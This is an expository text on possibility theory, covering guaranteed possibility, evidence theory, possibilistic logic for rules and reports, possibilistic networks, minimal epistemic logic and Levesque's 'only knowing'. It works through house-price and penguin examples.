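In a separate 2001 paper on fusion and revision, Dubois, Prade and Smets represented both kinds of information in evidence theory as well as in possibility theory. Smets's transferable belief model takes its weights on sets from evidence theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in 1976. A *mass function* m distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of states.

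Three sums summarise how a mass function bears on an event A, where A is not empty:

- the *belief* in A adds up the masses of all non-empty sets that lie inside A;
- the *plausibility* of A adds up the masses of all sets that share a state with A;
- the *commonality* of A, written q(A), adds up the masses of all sets that contain the whole of A.

The rules about house prices put mass 0.7 on {3, 4} and 0.3 on {2, 3, 4, 5}. They give these values:

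| Event | Belief | Plausibility | Commonality | Lowest π in the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3, 4} | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {4, 5} | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {2, 5} | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Belief and plausibility coincide with N and Π, and the last two columns agree. Dubois and colleagues cite Shafer's theorem that this always happens when the sets with positive mass are nested. The plausibility of a single state is then its degree π, and

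q(A) = the minimum of π(s) over all states s in A.

The commonality of A equals the lowest π in A because the sets are nested: each larger set keeps all the states of the previous one and adds some. As the sets grow, they contain the whole of A once they contain the state of A that joins last. That state belongs to the fewest sets, so it has the lowest π in A. The sets that contain it are exactly the sets that contain A, so their total mass is both its π and the commonality of A.

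So q is the guaranteed possibility measure, computed from π. Dubois and colleagues interpret q(A) as the portion of belief that may eventually be assigned to A, and they relate a high commonality to a lack of information.

Reports need a separate mass function, in which each set lists sales that all took place. If the doubtful report is true with probability 0.6, the mass is 0.6 on {3, 5} and 0.4 on {3}. The commonality is then 1 for {3}, 0.6 for {5}, 0.6 for {3, 5} and 0 for {3, 4}, which are the values of Δ computed from δ. The formula is the same as before, but each set now contains facts that hold together instead of rival candidates, and a high commonality shows strong support instead of ignorance.

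This difference also explains the two ways of merging masses. For rules, each pair of sets contributes its intersection, because the true price has to lie in both. For reports, each pair contributes its union. Suppose one register's report of a sale in band 3 is certain, so all its mass is on {3}, while a neighbour's report has mass 0.6 on {5} and 0.4 on the empty set, which stands for no sale. The unions are {3, 5} with mass 0.6 and {3} with mass 0.4, as above. The intersections would all be empty, so both sales would disappear.

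### A false report

Suppose a clerk enters a price of 250,000 euros as 520,000. The agent trusts the register completely, so δ(6) becomes 1. If observations have priority, π(6) rises from 0 to 1. The certainty that prices lie in bands 2 to 5 falls from 1 to 0, and N({3, 4}) also falls to 0. The error has cancelled both rules, and no later rule can lower π(6), because taking the maximum with δ restores it to 1 each time.

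More data makes this problem worse, because a larger register is more likely to contain an error. In a register of a thousand entries, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the probability of at least one error is about 63 per cent. Hundreds of correct sales in band 3 do not reduce the support that one wrong entry gives to band 6. A frequency table would show that entry as one among a thousand, but δ shows only that band 6 has full support.

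When the clerk finds the mistake, the agent must delete the entry, recompute δ, and restore π(6) = 0, which the revision overwrote. It can do this only if it has kept the original rules. Giving the firm rule priority over reports would have prevented the error, but it would also block reports of genuine sales above 500,000 euros if the market later rises. It seems better to record the conflict and check the contract of sale, which takes a few minutes and can show whether the rule or the entry is wrong.

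The minimum cannot undo a mistake either. If a source wrongly excludes band 4 with full certainty, π(4) drops to 0, and no further rule can raise it. A documented sale in band 4 can raise it, but only if observations have priority.

### Two sources that are not independent

Two estate agents each say, with certainty 0.7, that prices lie in bands 3 and 4. Combining their reports with the minimum leaves the certainty at 0.7. *Dempster's rule*, the standard way of merging masses in evidence theory, multiplies the masses and takes intersections. This puts all the mass on {3, 4} except the 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the case where both agents' evidence fails, so the certainty rises to 0.91. That is right if the agents reached their views separately, but if both relied on the same newspaper article, there is only one piece of evidence and the certainty should stay at 0.7.

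Dubois and colleagues point out that Dempster's rule requires distinct pieces of evidence, and that an agent who has only the sources' betting behaviour cannot assume distinctness. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* goes further, arguing that only analogies with other situations where the assumption proved sensible can justify treating sources as independent. An agent with good reason to think that sources are independent can multiply the degrees of possibility instead of taking the minimum. In this example that gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 outside bands 3 and 4, the same result as Dempster's rule.

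The agreement ends when the sources' ranges only overlap. Take again the two sources with certainty 0.7, one for bands 3 and 4 and the other for bands 4 and 5. If 0.7 is the probability that a source's evidence is sound, the plausibility of "band 3 or 5" depends on how often both are sound together:

| How the sources are related | Plausibility of "band 3 or 5" |
|---|---|
| sound or unsound together | 0.3 |
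| independent | 0.51 |
| unsound at different times | 0.6 |

The minimum gives 0.3, so using it here amounts to assuming that the sources always fail together. If the sources are independent, Dempster's rule produces masses on {3, 4} and {4, 5}, which are not nested. Bands 3 and 5 each have plausibility 0.3, and the pair has 0.51. A possibility measure would give the pair the maximum of the two single values, which is 0.3. The example illustrates an observation Dubois and Prade made in an older paper on belief functions, that Dempster's rule does not combine two possibility measures into a third.

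The minimum, which Dubois and colleagues call "hyper-cautious", is cautious only about letting agreement strengthen a belief. An agent who knows nothing about the dependence and wants to avoid excluding too much should report 0.6.

A cautious rule is harder to find outside possibility theory, because mass functions that are not nested may have no unique least committed combination. Destercke and Dubois (2011) describe several competing ways to apply the principle of least commitment, including a proposal to choose the merged belief functions with the least conflict.

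A rule and a report can depend on each other too. The estate agent may have heard of the sale in band 5, decided that the witness was unreliable, and chosen a certainty of 0.7 with that in mind. The report is then no new reason to lower the certainty to 0.4, as it would be if the estate agent had never heard of the sale. The pair (δ, π) is the same in both cases, so whoever merges the information has to ask the estate agent what the rule already takes into account.

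## Logical inference with the two measures

With six price bands, an agent can write out π and δ in full. If the states also record thirty yes-or-no attributes of each house, such as whether it has a garden, there are more than six billion states, too many to write out the distributions in practice. In *possibilistic logic*, the agent instead stores a few weighted statements and draws conclusions directly from them.

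The statements are formulas of ordinary logic, which join simple propositions by "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). The *models* of a formula are the states in which it is true. A weighted formula has one of two forms:

- (p, α) means N(p) ≥ α, so the agent is certain of p at least to degree α.
- [p, γ] means Δ(p) ≥ γ, so every model of p is possible for sure at least to degree γ.

A set of weighted formulas is a *base*. The house-price rules form a base K and the reports a base P:

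K = {(band 2, 3, 4 or 5; 1), (band 3 or 4; 0.7)}

P = {[band 3; 1], [band 5; 0.6]}

A state's π is 1 minus the highest certainty among the formulas in K that the state violates, or 1 if it violates none. Its δ is the highest strength among the formulas in P that the state satisfies, or 0 if it satisfies none.

| Band | Violates in K | π | Satisfies in P | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both formulas | 0 | none | 0 |
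| 2 | band 3 or 4 | 0.3 | none | 0 |
| 3 | none | 1 | band 3 | 1 |
| 4 | none | 1 | none | 0 |
| 5 | band 3 or 4 | 0.3 | band 5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | both formulas | 0 | none | 0 |

A weight is only a lower limit on certainty, so the resulting degree can be higher. Adding (band 3, 4 or 5; 0.4) to K would change nothing, because K already makes that event certain to degree 0.7.

### Resolution for rules

The main inference rule for K is a weighted version of *resolution*, a standard rule of automated reasoning:

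(¬a ∨ b, α), (a ∨ c, β) ⊢ (b ∨ c, min(α, β)).

The sign ⊢ means that the formula on its right follows from those on its left. Suppose an estate agent is certain to degree 0.8 that a house with a garden is in band 4, and to degree 0.9 that a house without one is in band 3. A buyer who doesn't know whether the house has a garden can be certain to degree 0.8 that it is in band 3 or 4. The rule is sound because the two premises together entail the conclusion, and the agent is as certain of both premises together as of the less certain one. According to Dubois and Prade, the idea that a conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise goes back to Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor.

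The minimum does not depend on how many weak premises there are. A conclusion that needs ten premises, each with certainty 0.9, still has certainty 0.9. If the degrees were lower bounds on probabilities, ten such premises would not guarantee the conclusion any probability above 0, because their chances of error could add up to 1. Dubois and Prade mention a refinement that keeps a list of all the weights in each proof and compares the lists.

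In return, inference stays simple. A conclusion (p, α) follows from K exactly when p follows, in classical logic, from the formulas in K with weight α or more. A program can find N(p) by adding (¬p, 1) to the base and looking for the highest degree at which it can derive a contradiction. It can use binary search on the weights, so a base with 16 different weights takes about four classical consistency tests. Resolution is *complete*, meaning that it derives everything that follows from π. The corresponding probabilistic rule, which gives the conclusion a probability of at least α + β − 1, is not complete, even when applied repeatedly.

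If K alone yields a contradiction, its inconsistency level is the highest degree at which it does so. Inference then uses only the formulas with greater weight and ignores the others. Adding the bank's rule (band 2; 0.8) to K raises the inconsistency level to 0.7. A formula such as "houses near the station have no garden", with certainty 0.5, is then ignored too, although it is unrelated to the disagreement about prices. Dubois and Prade call this the "drowning effect". One remedy they describe accepts a conclusion if it follows from some consistent set of formulas, each with more support than the negation of any formula in the set. The formula about the station passes this test, since nothing in the base supports its negation.

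### Resolution for reports

The rule for P exchanges "and" with "or":

[a ∧ b, α], [¬a ∧ c, β] ⊢ [b ∧ c, min(α, β)].

In any state where b and c both hold, a is either true or false, so one of the two reports covers that state.

For example, suppose reliable reports show houses with a garden selling in band 3, both near the station and away from it: [garden ∧ band 3; 1]. A less reliable report describes a house without a garden that sold in band 3 near the station: [no garden ∧ near the station ∧ band 3; 0.6]. The rule gives [near the station ∧ band 3; 0.6]. The agent can drop the garden from the description because the reports cover houses with and without one.

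Inference from reports goes from the general to the specific, the reverse of inference from certainty. If p entails q, then (q, α) follows from (p, α), but [p, γ] follows from [q, γ]. The certainty that the price is in band 3 or 4 carries over to "band 3, 4 or 5". The support of 0.6 for "band 3 or 5" carries over to "band 5". A program that applied the rule for certainty to reports would infer "band 4 or 5" from "band 5", and so give band 4 support that no sale provides.

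This makes it risky to leave out details. From [garden ∧ band 3; 1] the agent can infer [garden ∧ band 3 ∧ swimming pool; 1]. The inference is correct if every kind of house with a garden has sold in band 3, but a single sale of a house without a pool is not enough to establish this. An agent should therefore enter each sale with all the attributes that the states distinguish. Resolution can then remove an attribute only when there are sales both with and without it, so reaching a statement that leaves ten yes-or-no attributes open requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different kinds of sale.

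The two laws for "and" and "or" determine the usual form of each base. Since N(p ∧ q) is the minimum of N(p) and N(q), an agent can split (p ∧ q, α) into (p, α) and (q, α). Repeated splitting leaves *clauses*, which join simple propositions or their negations by "or". Since Δ(p ∨ q) is the minimum of Δ(p) and Δ(q), the agent can likewise split [p ∨ q, γ] into [p, γ] and [q, γ], which leaves *phrases*, which join them by "and". *Modeling positive and negative information in possibility theory* accordingly describes K as a conjunction of clauses and P as a disjunction of phrases.

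An agent can check the coherence condition without listing any states when the bases are in this form. δ exceeds π at a state exactly when that state satisfies a phrase [q, γ] and violates a clause (p, α), with γ + α greater than 1. Some state satisfies the phrase and violates the clause unless the two share a proposition, because a shared proposition makes the clause true whenever the phrase is. In the house example, the phrase "band 5" and the clause "band 3 or 4" share no proposition, and 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, so this pair violates the coherence condition. The other three pairs satisfy it.

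To find Δ(p), the agent adds [¬p, 1] to P and finds the highest degree γ at which [⊤, γ] follows, where ⊤ is a formula true in every state. This γ is the lowest support across all states. Adding [¬p, 1] gives full support to every state outside p, so γ is also the lowest support within p, which is Δ(p). For "band 3 or 5", Δ(p) is 0.6.

A formula [⊤, γ] that follows from P alone corresponds to a contradiction in K. When the base contains desires, Dubois, Lorini and Prade, in *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, treat the formula's degree as a fault and call it the level of unacceptability. In a base of house sales, such a formula shows only that every kind of house has sold.

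Both kinds of base are lists of formulas that all hold together, so expressing that an agent is *not* certain of p requires a richer logic.

### Beliefs and observed facts

Each of the two resolution rules belongs to a different tradition in information engineering, according to *Knowledge-Driven versus data-driven logics*, by Dubois, the logician Petr Hájek and Prade. Knowledge representation uses logic to express an agent's beliefs. The other tradition builds models from observed data and generally doesn't use logic. Dubois, Hájek and Prade give this second tradition a logic by treating a set of formulas as a set of observed facts.

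The difference appears even without degrees. As beliefs, the formulas "band 3 or 4" and "band 4 or 5" leave only band 4 possible, because the price must satisfy both. As observed facts, they make bands 3, 4 and 5 all possible, because each formula contributes its own states. The same formulas therefore have opposite effects in the two traditions, so a program that reads them from a file must distinguish between the two kinds.

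Fuzzy rules, which relate vague conditions such as "the room is warm" to vague conclusions, made the boundary between knowledge and data less clear. Some engineers use them to express knowledge, and others to approximate a function from data. Dubois and his co-authors classify the rules that Ebrahim Mamdani introduced for controlling machines as representing data. They also apply the distinction to belief functions and to *epistemic logic*, the logic of knowledge and belief, where Δ corresponds to a different operator from the usual one for belief.

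A logic that combines the two operators can handle beliefs and observations together, and a completeness theorem has been proved for it. Without this logic, a program could apply each resolution rule only to the base it was designed for and would have to check separately that the results agree.

### Conditional guaranteed possibility

An agent who looks only at the cases where A holds may want to know whether the reports favour B among them. Benferhat and colleagues define the *conditional guaranteed possibility* Δ(B | A) by an equation that mirrors the one for conditional possibility, with the maximum in place of the minimum:

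Δ(A and B) = max(Δ(B | A), Δ(A)).

So "A and B" has support either because the whole of A does or because B does in the context of A. Maximal specificity selects the lowest solution:

Δ(B | A) = Δ(A and B) if Δ(A and B) > Δ(A), and Δ(B | A) = 0 otherwise.

If the price is in band 3 or 4, the context has support 0, because band 4 has support 0. Band 3 has more support than the context, so its conditional degree is 1, while band 4's is 0. If the price is in band 3 or 5, the context has support 0.6. Band 3's conditional degree is again 1, and band 5's is 0 because its support of 0.6 is no higher than the context's.

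The 0 for band 5 means that the reports do not favour band 5 over the rest of the context, not that nobody has reported a sale there. In general, Δ(B | A) is positive exactly when "A and B" has more support than "A and not B", so B and "not B" can never both have a positive degree in the same context. Replacing δ with these conditional degrees would erase a genuine report, so the definition is useful for comparing cases but unsuitable for updating the record.

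### Ranking states from rules with exceptions

Comparisons of this kind can also serve as input. A rule such as "birds fly" has exceptions, and the person who states it can rarely attach a degree to it. Possibility theory therefore interprets "if a, then generally b" as a comparison, Π(a ∧ b) > Π(a ∧ ¬b). Benferhat and colleagues add a version for guaranteed possibility, Δ(a ∧ b) > Δ(a ∧ ¬b), and give an algorithm that turns a set of such rules into a ranking of the states. It fills the ranks from the bottom, following maximal specificity:

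1. Put in the lowest unfilled rank every remaining state that does not belong to the left side, a ∧ b, of any remaining constraint.
2. Delete each constraint that has one of these states on its right side, a ∧ ¬b. Its right-hand minimum is now lower than its left-hand minimum, so the ranking satisfies it.
3. Repeat with the remaining states. If step 1 finds no state to place, the rules contradict one another.

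For Π, the algorithm works from the top. It places every state that is not on the right side of any remaining constraint, then deletes the constraints that have a newly placed state on their left side.

Benferhat and colleagues apply their algorithm to three rules: p gives q, p gives ¬r, and q gives r. They leave the letters uninterpreted, but if p stands for "penguin", q for "bird" and r for "flies", the rules say that penguins are birds, penguins do not fly, and birds fly. Dubois and colleagues rank the rules of this classic example under Π in *Nonmonotonic Desires*.

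Under Δ, the left sides of the three constraints contain four of the eight states: pqr, pq¬r, p¬q¬r and ¬pqr. The other four go to the bottom rank. Each constraint has at least one of these bottom states on its right side, so step 2 deletes all three constraints, and the four listed states form a second rank.

Under Π, the states ¬pqr, ¬p¬qr and ¬p¬q¬r are on no right side, so they go to the top. The first is a flying bird that is not a penguin, which satisfies "birds fly", so that constraint is dropped. The states pq¬r and ¬pq¬r are not on the right side of either remaining constraint, so they form the second rank. The state pq¬r, a penguin that is a bird and doesn't fly, satisfies both rules about penguins, so the last three states form the third rank.

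| State | Rank under Π | Rank under Δ |
|---|---|---|
| flying bird, not a penguin (¬pqr) | 1 | 1 |
| flying, neither bird nor penguin (¬p¬qr) | 1 | 2 |
| not flying, neither bird nor penguin (¬p¬q¬r) | 1 | 2 |
| penguin, bird, not flying (pq¬r) | 2 | 1 |
| bird, not a penguin, not flying (¬pq¬r) | 2 | 2 |
| penguin, bird, flying (pqr) | 3 | 1 |
| penguin, not a bird, flying (p¬qr) | 3 | 2 |
| penguin, not a bird, not flying (p¬q¬r) | 3 | 1 |

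The rules do not cover things that are neither birds nor penguins, so Π gives them its highest value and Δ its lowest. As with band 4, these are the uninformative ends of the two scales.

The flying penguin that is a bird is in the lowest rank under Π and the highest under Δ. Under Π, "birds fly" holds if some flying bird outranks every bird that does not fly. Under Δ, every flying bird, including flying penguins, must have more support than the least supported bird that does not fly. The rule "penguins do not fly" holds under Δ only because the absurd flying penguin that is not a bird is at the bottom. Among penguins that are birds, Δ ranks flying and not flying equally. So the Δ version is a poor way to express rules of thumb about the world. It suits someone who wants to vouch for all the cases on the left side.

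The Π ranking translates into weighted formulas. Dubois and colleagues give its ranks the degrees 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the necessity of each rule then follows:

K = {(¬p ∨ ¬r, 2/3), (¬p ∨ q, 2/3), (¬q ∨ r, 1/3)}.

If an agent knows only that Tweety is a bird, resolution gives "Tweety flies" with certainty 1/3. If the agent then learns that Tweety is a penguin, the base yields a contradiction at level 1/3. The agent can no longer safely conclude that Tweety flies, but it can conclude that Tweety does not fly, because that has certainty 2/3, which is above the level of the contradiction. The ranking assigns higher weights to more specific rules, so nobody has to choose the weights.

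### Networks with a pair at each node

Experts often find it easier to state what influences what than to write formulas. A *possibilistic network*, the counterpart of a Bayesian network, has a node for each variable and arrows from each variable to those it influences. Each node has a table that gives the possibility of each of its values for every combination of values of its *parents*, the nodes with arrows leading to it. The possibility of a complete state, which assigns a value to every variable, is the minimum of the table entries that apply to it, or their product in a numerical setting.

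*Possibilistic logic bases and possibilistic graphs* (Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues, 1999) shows how to translate such a network into a possibilistic logic base. If a value x has possibility α when its parents have the values u, the corresponding formula is (¬x ∨ ¬u, 1 − α). If the network combines possibilities with the minimum, each conditional possibility below 1 gives one formula, and the paper's example with five variables needs six. With the product, the same network needs roughly twice as many.

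The product has the advantage that a network using it always returns the numbers the expert entered. With the minimum, a conditional possibility may come out as 1 instead. Suppose Π(a) = 1 and Π(¬a) = 1/4, and b has possibility 1/3 whether or not a holds, while ¬b has possibility 1. Under the minimum, the states ¬a ∧ b and ¬a ∧ ¬b both get 1/4. They are therefore equally possible given ¬a, so Π(b | ¬a) is 1 instead of 1/3.

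To include positive information, Benferhat and colleagues put a pair (Δ, Π) in each table entry, with Δ no greater than Π. For the two values of a variable, the higher Π must be 1 and the lower Δ must be 0. The agent computes π for a complete state as the minimum of the Π entries and δ as the maximum of the Δ entries.

The result may be incoherent even if every entry is coherent. Benferhat and colleagues give the example of two nodes without an arrow between them. The value x has the pair (0.3, 0.3) and y has (0.5, 0.6), while ¬x and ¬y both have (0, 1).

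| State | π | δ | δ after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ∧ y | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| x ∧ ¬y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ¬x ∧ y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ¬x ∧ ¬y | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The state x ∧ y has δ = 0.5 but π = 0.3, because the entry Δ(y) = 0.5 guarantees a possibility of at least 0.5 to every state in which y holds, while the entry for x limits every state in which x holds to 0.3. The same conflict appears in the check on clauses and phrases, because the phrase [y, 0.5] and the clause (¬x, 0.7) share no proposition and their weights add up to 1.2, which exceeds 1.

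The repair replaces δ with the lower of δ and π in each state, which gives rules priority over observations. It reduces Δ(y) from 0.5 to 0.3, so the network no longer returns the number the expert entered for y. Raising π to 0.5 in the state x ∧ y would preserve that number but change Π(x) from 0.3 to 0.5. The expert has to withdraw one of the two entries, and the formulas do not determine which one.

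Separate nodes are also a poor way to record sales. Suppose a network has one node for the price band and another for whether the house has a pool, with no arrow between them. If the modeller enters a well-documented sale of a house with a pool as Δ(pool) = 1, the maximum gives full support to houses with pools in all six bands, including band 4. To record the sale correctly, the modeller has to connect the nodes with an arrow and put the support in the entry that combines a pool with the price band of the sale. With many attributes, this requires a table entry for each combination that has sold, so the network is no longer compact, which was the reason for using it.

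## Reasoning about what an agent does not know

Weighted formulas cannot express that an agent is *not* certain of something, and ordinary logic has the same limit, as Dubois points out. When a set of formulas implies neither p nor "not p", a reader can tell from the whole set that p is unknown, but no formula in the language can express this. The formula "p or not p" does not express it, because it is true whatever anybody knows.

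By convention, an agent does not know anything that its own belief base does not imply. This convention fails when one agent describes another, because the description is seldom complete. If an observer has written nothing about whether a buyer knows the asking price, the buyer may not know it, or the observer may not know whether the buyer does.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty and Explicit Ignorance in Generalized Possibilistic Logic* (Dubois, Prade and Schockaert, 2014) illustrates the problem with a coin. An agent tosses it, looks at it and keeps the result private. There are three epistemic states about the coin: {heads}, {tails} and {heads, tails}. An observer who saw the agent look knows that the agent is in {heads} or {tails}, but not which.

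A possibilistic base cannot record that an agent knows how a coin landed when the observer doesn't know which side the agent saw. Including both (tails, 1) and (not tails, 1) is a contradiction, and (tails or not tails, 1) is a tautology that adds no information. Leaving the coin out represents the agent as ignorant, which the observer knows is false. The observer needs to join two statements of certainty with "or", which the language does not allow. The observer's knowledge about the agent is a set of two epistemic states, {heads} and {tails}, and merging them into the single state {heads, tails} loses the information that the agent knows the outcome.

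### A minimal epistemic logic

Banerjee and Dubois (2014), in *A simple logic for reasoning about incomplete knowledge*, supply the missing connectives with a logic called MEL, for "minimal epistemic logic". Its lower tier consists of ordinary propositions such as p and q. Its upper tier combines statements of the form □p, "the agent is certain of p", using "not", "and" and "or". Every ordinary proposition in a MEL formula appears within exactly one □. The formula ◇p abbreviates ¬□¬p, "the agent has not ruled out p".

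| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □¬p | the agent is certain that p is false |
| ¬□p | the agent is not certain of p |
| □p ∨ □¬p | the agent knows whether p |
| ◇p ∧ ◇¬p | the agent is ignorant about p |

Each model is an epistemic state E, which satisfies □p if p is true in every state in E, so □p means N(p) = 1 and ◇p means Π(p) = 1. "Not", "and" and "or" work as usual. The formula □tails ∨ □¬tails therefore has exactly two models, {tails} and {heads}, as needed for the coin example.

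The logic keeps the axioms of propositional logic for the upper tier, with modus ponens as the only rule of inference, and adds three more:

- **K:** □(p → q) → (□p → □q). An agent who is certain of an implication and of its premise is certain of its conclusion.
- **D:** □p → ◇p. An agent who is certain of p has not ruled p out. This corresponds to the requirement that E not be empty.
- **Nec:** □p for every p that is true in all states.

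These axioms are sound and complete, meaning that they prove exactly the formulas that hold in every epistemic state. A program for classical logic can do the proofs if it treats each □p as a simple proposition and the axioms as extra premises.

The intended use is a conversation, according to Banerjee, Dubois and colleagues, in *On the relation between possibilistic logic and modal logics of belief*. One agent collects another's testimony and works out beliefs that the other holds but did not reveal. Suppose an estate agent says he is certain that the house is in band 4 if it has a garden. He adds that he would not rule out a garden. The listener knows that he has visited the house, so he knows whether it has one. She writes

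□(garden → band 4), ◇garden, □garden ∨ □¬garden.

◇garden means that he is not certain there is no garden, so the third formula leaves only □garden. By axiom K, he is then certain that the price is in band 4, although he never said so.

### Five verdicts instead of three

An observer using classical logic can reach three verdicts on p: it is true, it is false, or the observer does not know. Dubois, Prade and Schockaert distinguish five verdicts in MEL, all about what the agent knows of p.

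| What the observer can derive | Verdict | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| □p | the agent knows that p is true | the agent announced tails |
| □¬p | the agent knows that p is false | the agent announced heads |
| □p ∨ □¬p, but neither part alone | the agent knows whether p, and the observer does not know which | the agent looked and kept quiet |
| ◇p ∧ ◇¬p | the agent is ignorant about p | nobody has looked |
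| neither □p ∨ □¬p nor ◇p ∧ ◇¬p | the observer does not know whether the agent is ignorant | the agent may have looked |

The last verdict covers three of the seven states that the observer's information can be in. An agent can be certain of p, certain of "not p", or ignorant, and the information can leave open any non-empty combination of these cases. Suppose the observer has seen that the coin shows tails and trusts the agent not to hold false beliefs. The agent then either knows that it is tails or is ignorant. The observer can't tell which, but can derive ◇tails, which an observer with no information cannot.

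Classical logic has only three verdicts because a classical theory describes one epistemic state, the set of all states in which the theory is true. A theory in MEL describes a set of epistemic states, and the agent may know p in some of them but not in others.

The third verdict makes little sense for one's own beliefs. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses pointed out in 1985 that someone reasoning about their own beliefs should be able to assert "I know p or I know q" only if they can assert one of the two. In *Generalized Possibilistic Logic* (2017), Dubois, Prade and Schockaert accordingly call their logic "alter-epistemic", a logic of somebody else's knowledge, in contrast to *autoepistemic* logics, in which an agent reflects on its own knowledge.

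### Adding degrees

*Generalised possibilistic logic*, or GPL, extends MEL from plain to graded epistemic states. Its basic statements have the form N(p) ≥ λ, where λ comes from a finite scale 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1, and its models are the normalised possibility distributions on that scale. When k = 1, GPL is MEL. GPL keeps MEL's axiom K at each degree and Nec at degree 1. Axiom D becomes stronger: if N(p) ≥ λ for any positive λ, then Π(p) = 1. With a further axiom, W, any lower bound on an agent's certainty implies all smaller ones, so N(p) ≥ 0.7 implies N(p) ≥ 0.4.

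The finite scale makes negation easy to interpret. On a scale of tenths, denying that N({3, 4}) ≥ 0.7 means that N({3, 4}) is at most 0.6, so the other four price bands have a joint possibility of at least 0.4. With infinitely many degrees, completeness fails. The statements N(p) ≥ λ for all λ below 1/2 together entail N(p) ≥ 1/2, but a proof can use only finitely many of them, and no finite subset entails N(p) ≥ 1/2.

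When possibility comes in degrees, "not ruled out" can mean two things that MEL cannot distinguish. The agent may be less than fully certain that p is false, or may have no reason at all to believe that p is false. In the house example, band 5 has possibility 0.3, so it meets only the first, weaker condition.

Degrees also allow comparisons. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, an agent finds it more plausible that Wales won its first game in the Six Nations rugby championship than that England did. This holds if Π(Wales won) ≥ λ > Π(England won) for some degree λ on the scale, so k statements joined by "or" can express the comparison without fixing either degree. An observer can also record that the agent is more certain of one of two propositions without specifying which.

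### "All the agent knows is p"

□p puts a lower limit on what the agent knows. An agent who is certain that a house has a garden may also know that it has a pool. To express that the agent knows *only* that the house has a garden, the observer also needs an upper limit. The guaranteed possibility measure Δ provides one when it is computed from π, as it is throughout this section. N(p) = 1 means that the agent has ruled out every state in which p is false, and Δ(p) = 1 means that it has ruled out no state in which p is true.

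The propositions "garden" and "pool" give four states: GP (a garden and a pool), G (only a garden), P (only a pool) and O (neither). Six of the fifteen non-empty sets of these states satisfy at least one of the two conditions for "garden".

| Epistemic state | N(garden) = 1 | Δ(garden) = 1 | What the agent knows about the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| {GP} | yes | no | there is one |
| {G} | yes | no | there is none |
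| {GP, G} | yes | yes | nothing |
| {GP, G, P} | no | yes | nothing |
| {GP, G, O} | no | yes | nothing |
| {GP, G, P, O} | no | yes | nothing |

Only {GP, G} satisfies both conditions. The observer can derive from them that the agent does not know whether there is a pool, which does not follow from N(garden) = 1.

The method extends to degrees. Suppose all an agent knows is that prices lie in bands 3 and 4 with certainty 0.7. The observer writes N({3, 4}) ≥ 0.7, Δ({3, 4}) ≥ 1 and, for the set of all six bands, Δ ≥ 0.3. Only the distribution (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1, 0.3, 0.3) satisfies all three. Minimal specificity selects the same distribution for this rule, but it is a policy for reading a base, whereas the Δ statements put the limit in the base itself. Since an observer can specify any single distribution this way, joining several such descriptions with "or" can describe any set of epistemic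 states.

Often an observer knows the limits of an agent's knowledge on only one topic. In the rugby example, all the agent knows about the games of round 3 is that Wales won. The constraint Δ(Wales won in round 3) = 1 would be too strong, because it implies that the agent does not know who won in round 2 either. Dubois and colleagues therefore define a version of Δ restricted to a set X of simple propositions. It requires the agent to consider possible every combination of truth values for the propositions in X that is consistent with p, and does not restrict what the agent knows about anything else. The agent may still know of links between topics, for instance that England won in round 3 if and only if it won in round 2.

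An observer can also assume that the agent knows no more than the formulas require, without stating the limits of its knowledge. The observer then considers only the least specific epistemic states, and there may be more than one if the language includes "or". "The agent knows there is a garden or knows there is a pool" has two, {GP, G} and {GP, P}. A *cautious* conclusion, such as "the agent knows exactly one of the two facts", holds in both. A *brave* conclusion, such as "the agent knows there is a garden", needs to hold in only one. Neither conclusion follows from the formula in the ordinary sense, since the agent might know both facts, as in {GP}, or know that there is a pool but no garden, as in {P}.

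### Levesque's "only knowing"

The computer scientist Hector Levesque had the same idea earlier. His *All I know* (1990) adds to a logic of belief an operator O, where Op means that p is all the agent believes. Halpern and Lakemeyer (2001), in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, explain O as the combination of two simpler operators. The first, L, means that the agent believes at least p, so p is true in every world the agent considers possible. The second, which Levesque writes N although it is not a necessity measure, concerns the worlds the agent does not consider possible. Applied to "not p", it means that p is false in all of those worlds, so the agent considers every world where p is true possible. This is the condition Δ(p) = 1. For a proposition p without belief operators, exactly one set of worlds therefore satisfies Op, as Rosati (1999) notes in *On the decidability and complexity of reasoning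 about only knowing*, and it is the only set that satisfies both N(p) = 1 and Δ(p) = 1.

Levesque's language goes further because p may itself contain belief operators. He wanted to capture default reasoning, in which an agent whose only information is that Tweety is a bird and that most birds fly concludes that Tweety flies. The default is usually written "if Tweety is a bird and I do not believe that Tweety doesn't fly, then Tweety flies". If the agent did believe that Tweety doesn't fly, the default would have no effect, and all the agent knew would be that Tweety is a bird. That gives no reason to believe that Tweety doesn't fly, which contradicts the assumption. The agent therefore lacks this belief, so the default applies and the agent believes that Tweety flies. MEL cannot express this default because the default puts a statement of belief inside the content of a belief. Possibilistic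 logic also concludes that Tweety flies, but does so by ranking the states.

Rosati shows that "all I know is that I know p" has no model unless p is true in every world. Whether the agent knows p is the same in every world, so the agent would have to consider either all worlds possible or none. If it considers all worlds possible, it does not know p, so it should consider none possible. If it considers none possible, it trivially knows everything, so it should consider all worlds possible. An agent that knows only "p, and I know p" does not have this problem.

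### What the extra language costs

Checking whether one GPL formula entails another is *coNP-complete*, as in classical logic. So whenever an entailment fails, there is a short counterexample that a program can check quickly, though finding it may take very long.

In MEL, a counterexample is an epistemic state (a set of states) that satisfies the premise and violates the conclusion. This set might contain billions of states, but □p stays true when states are removed, and ◇q needs only one state in which q is true. So one can shrink the counterexample to one such state for each ◇ statement that has to hold.

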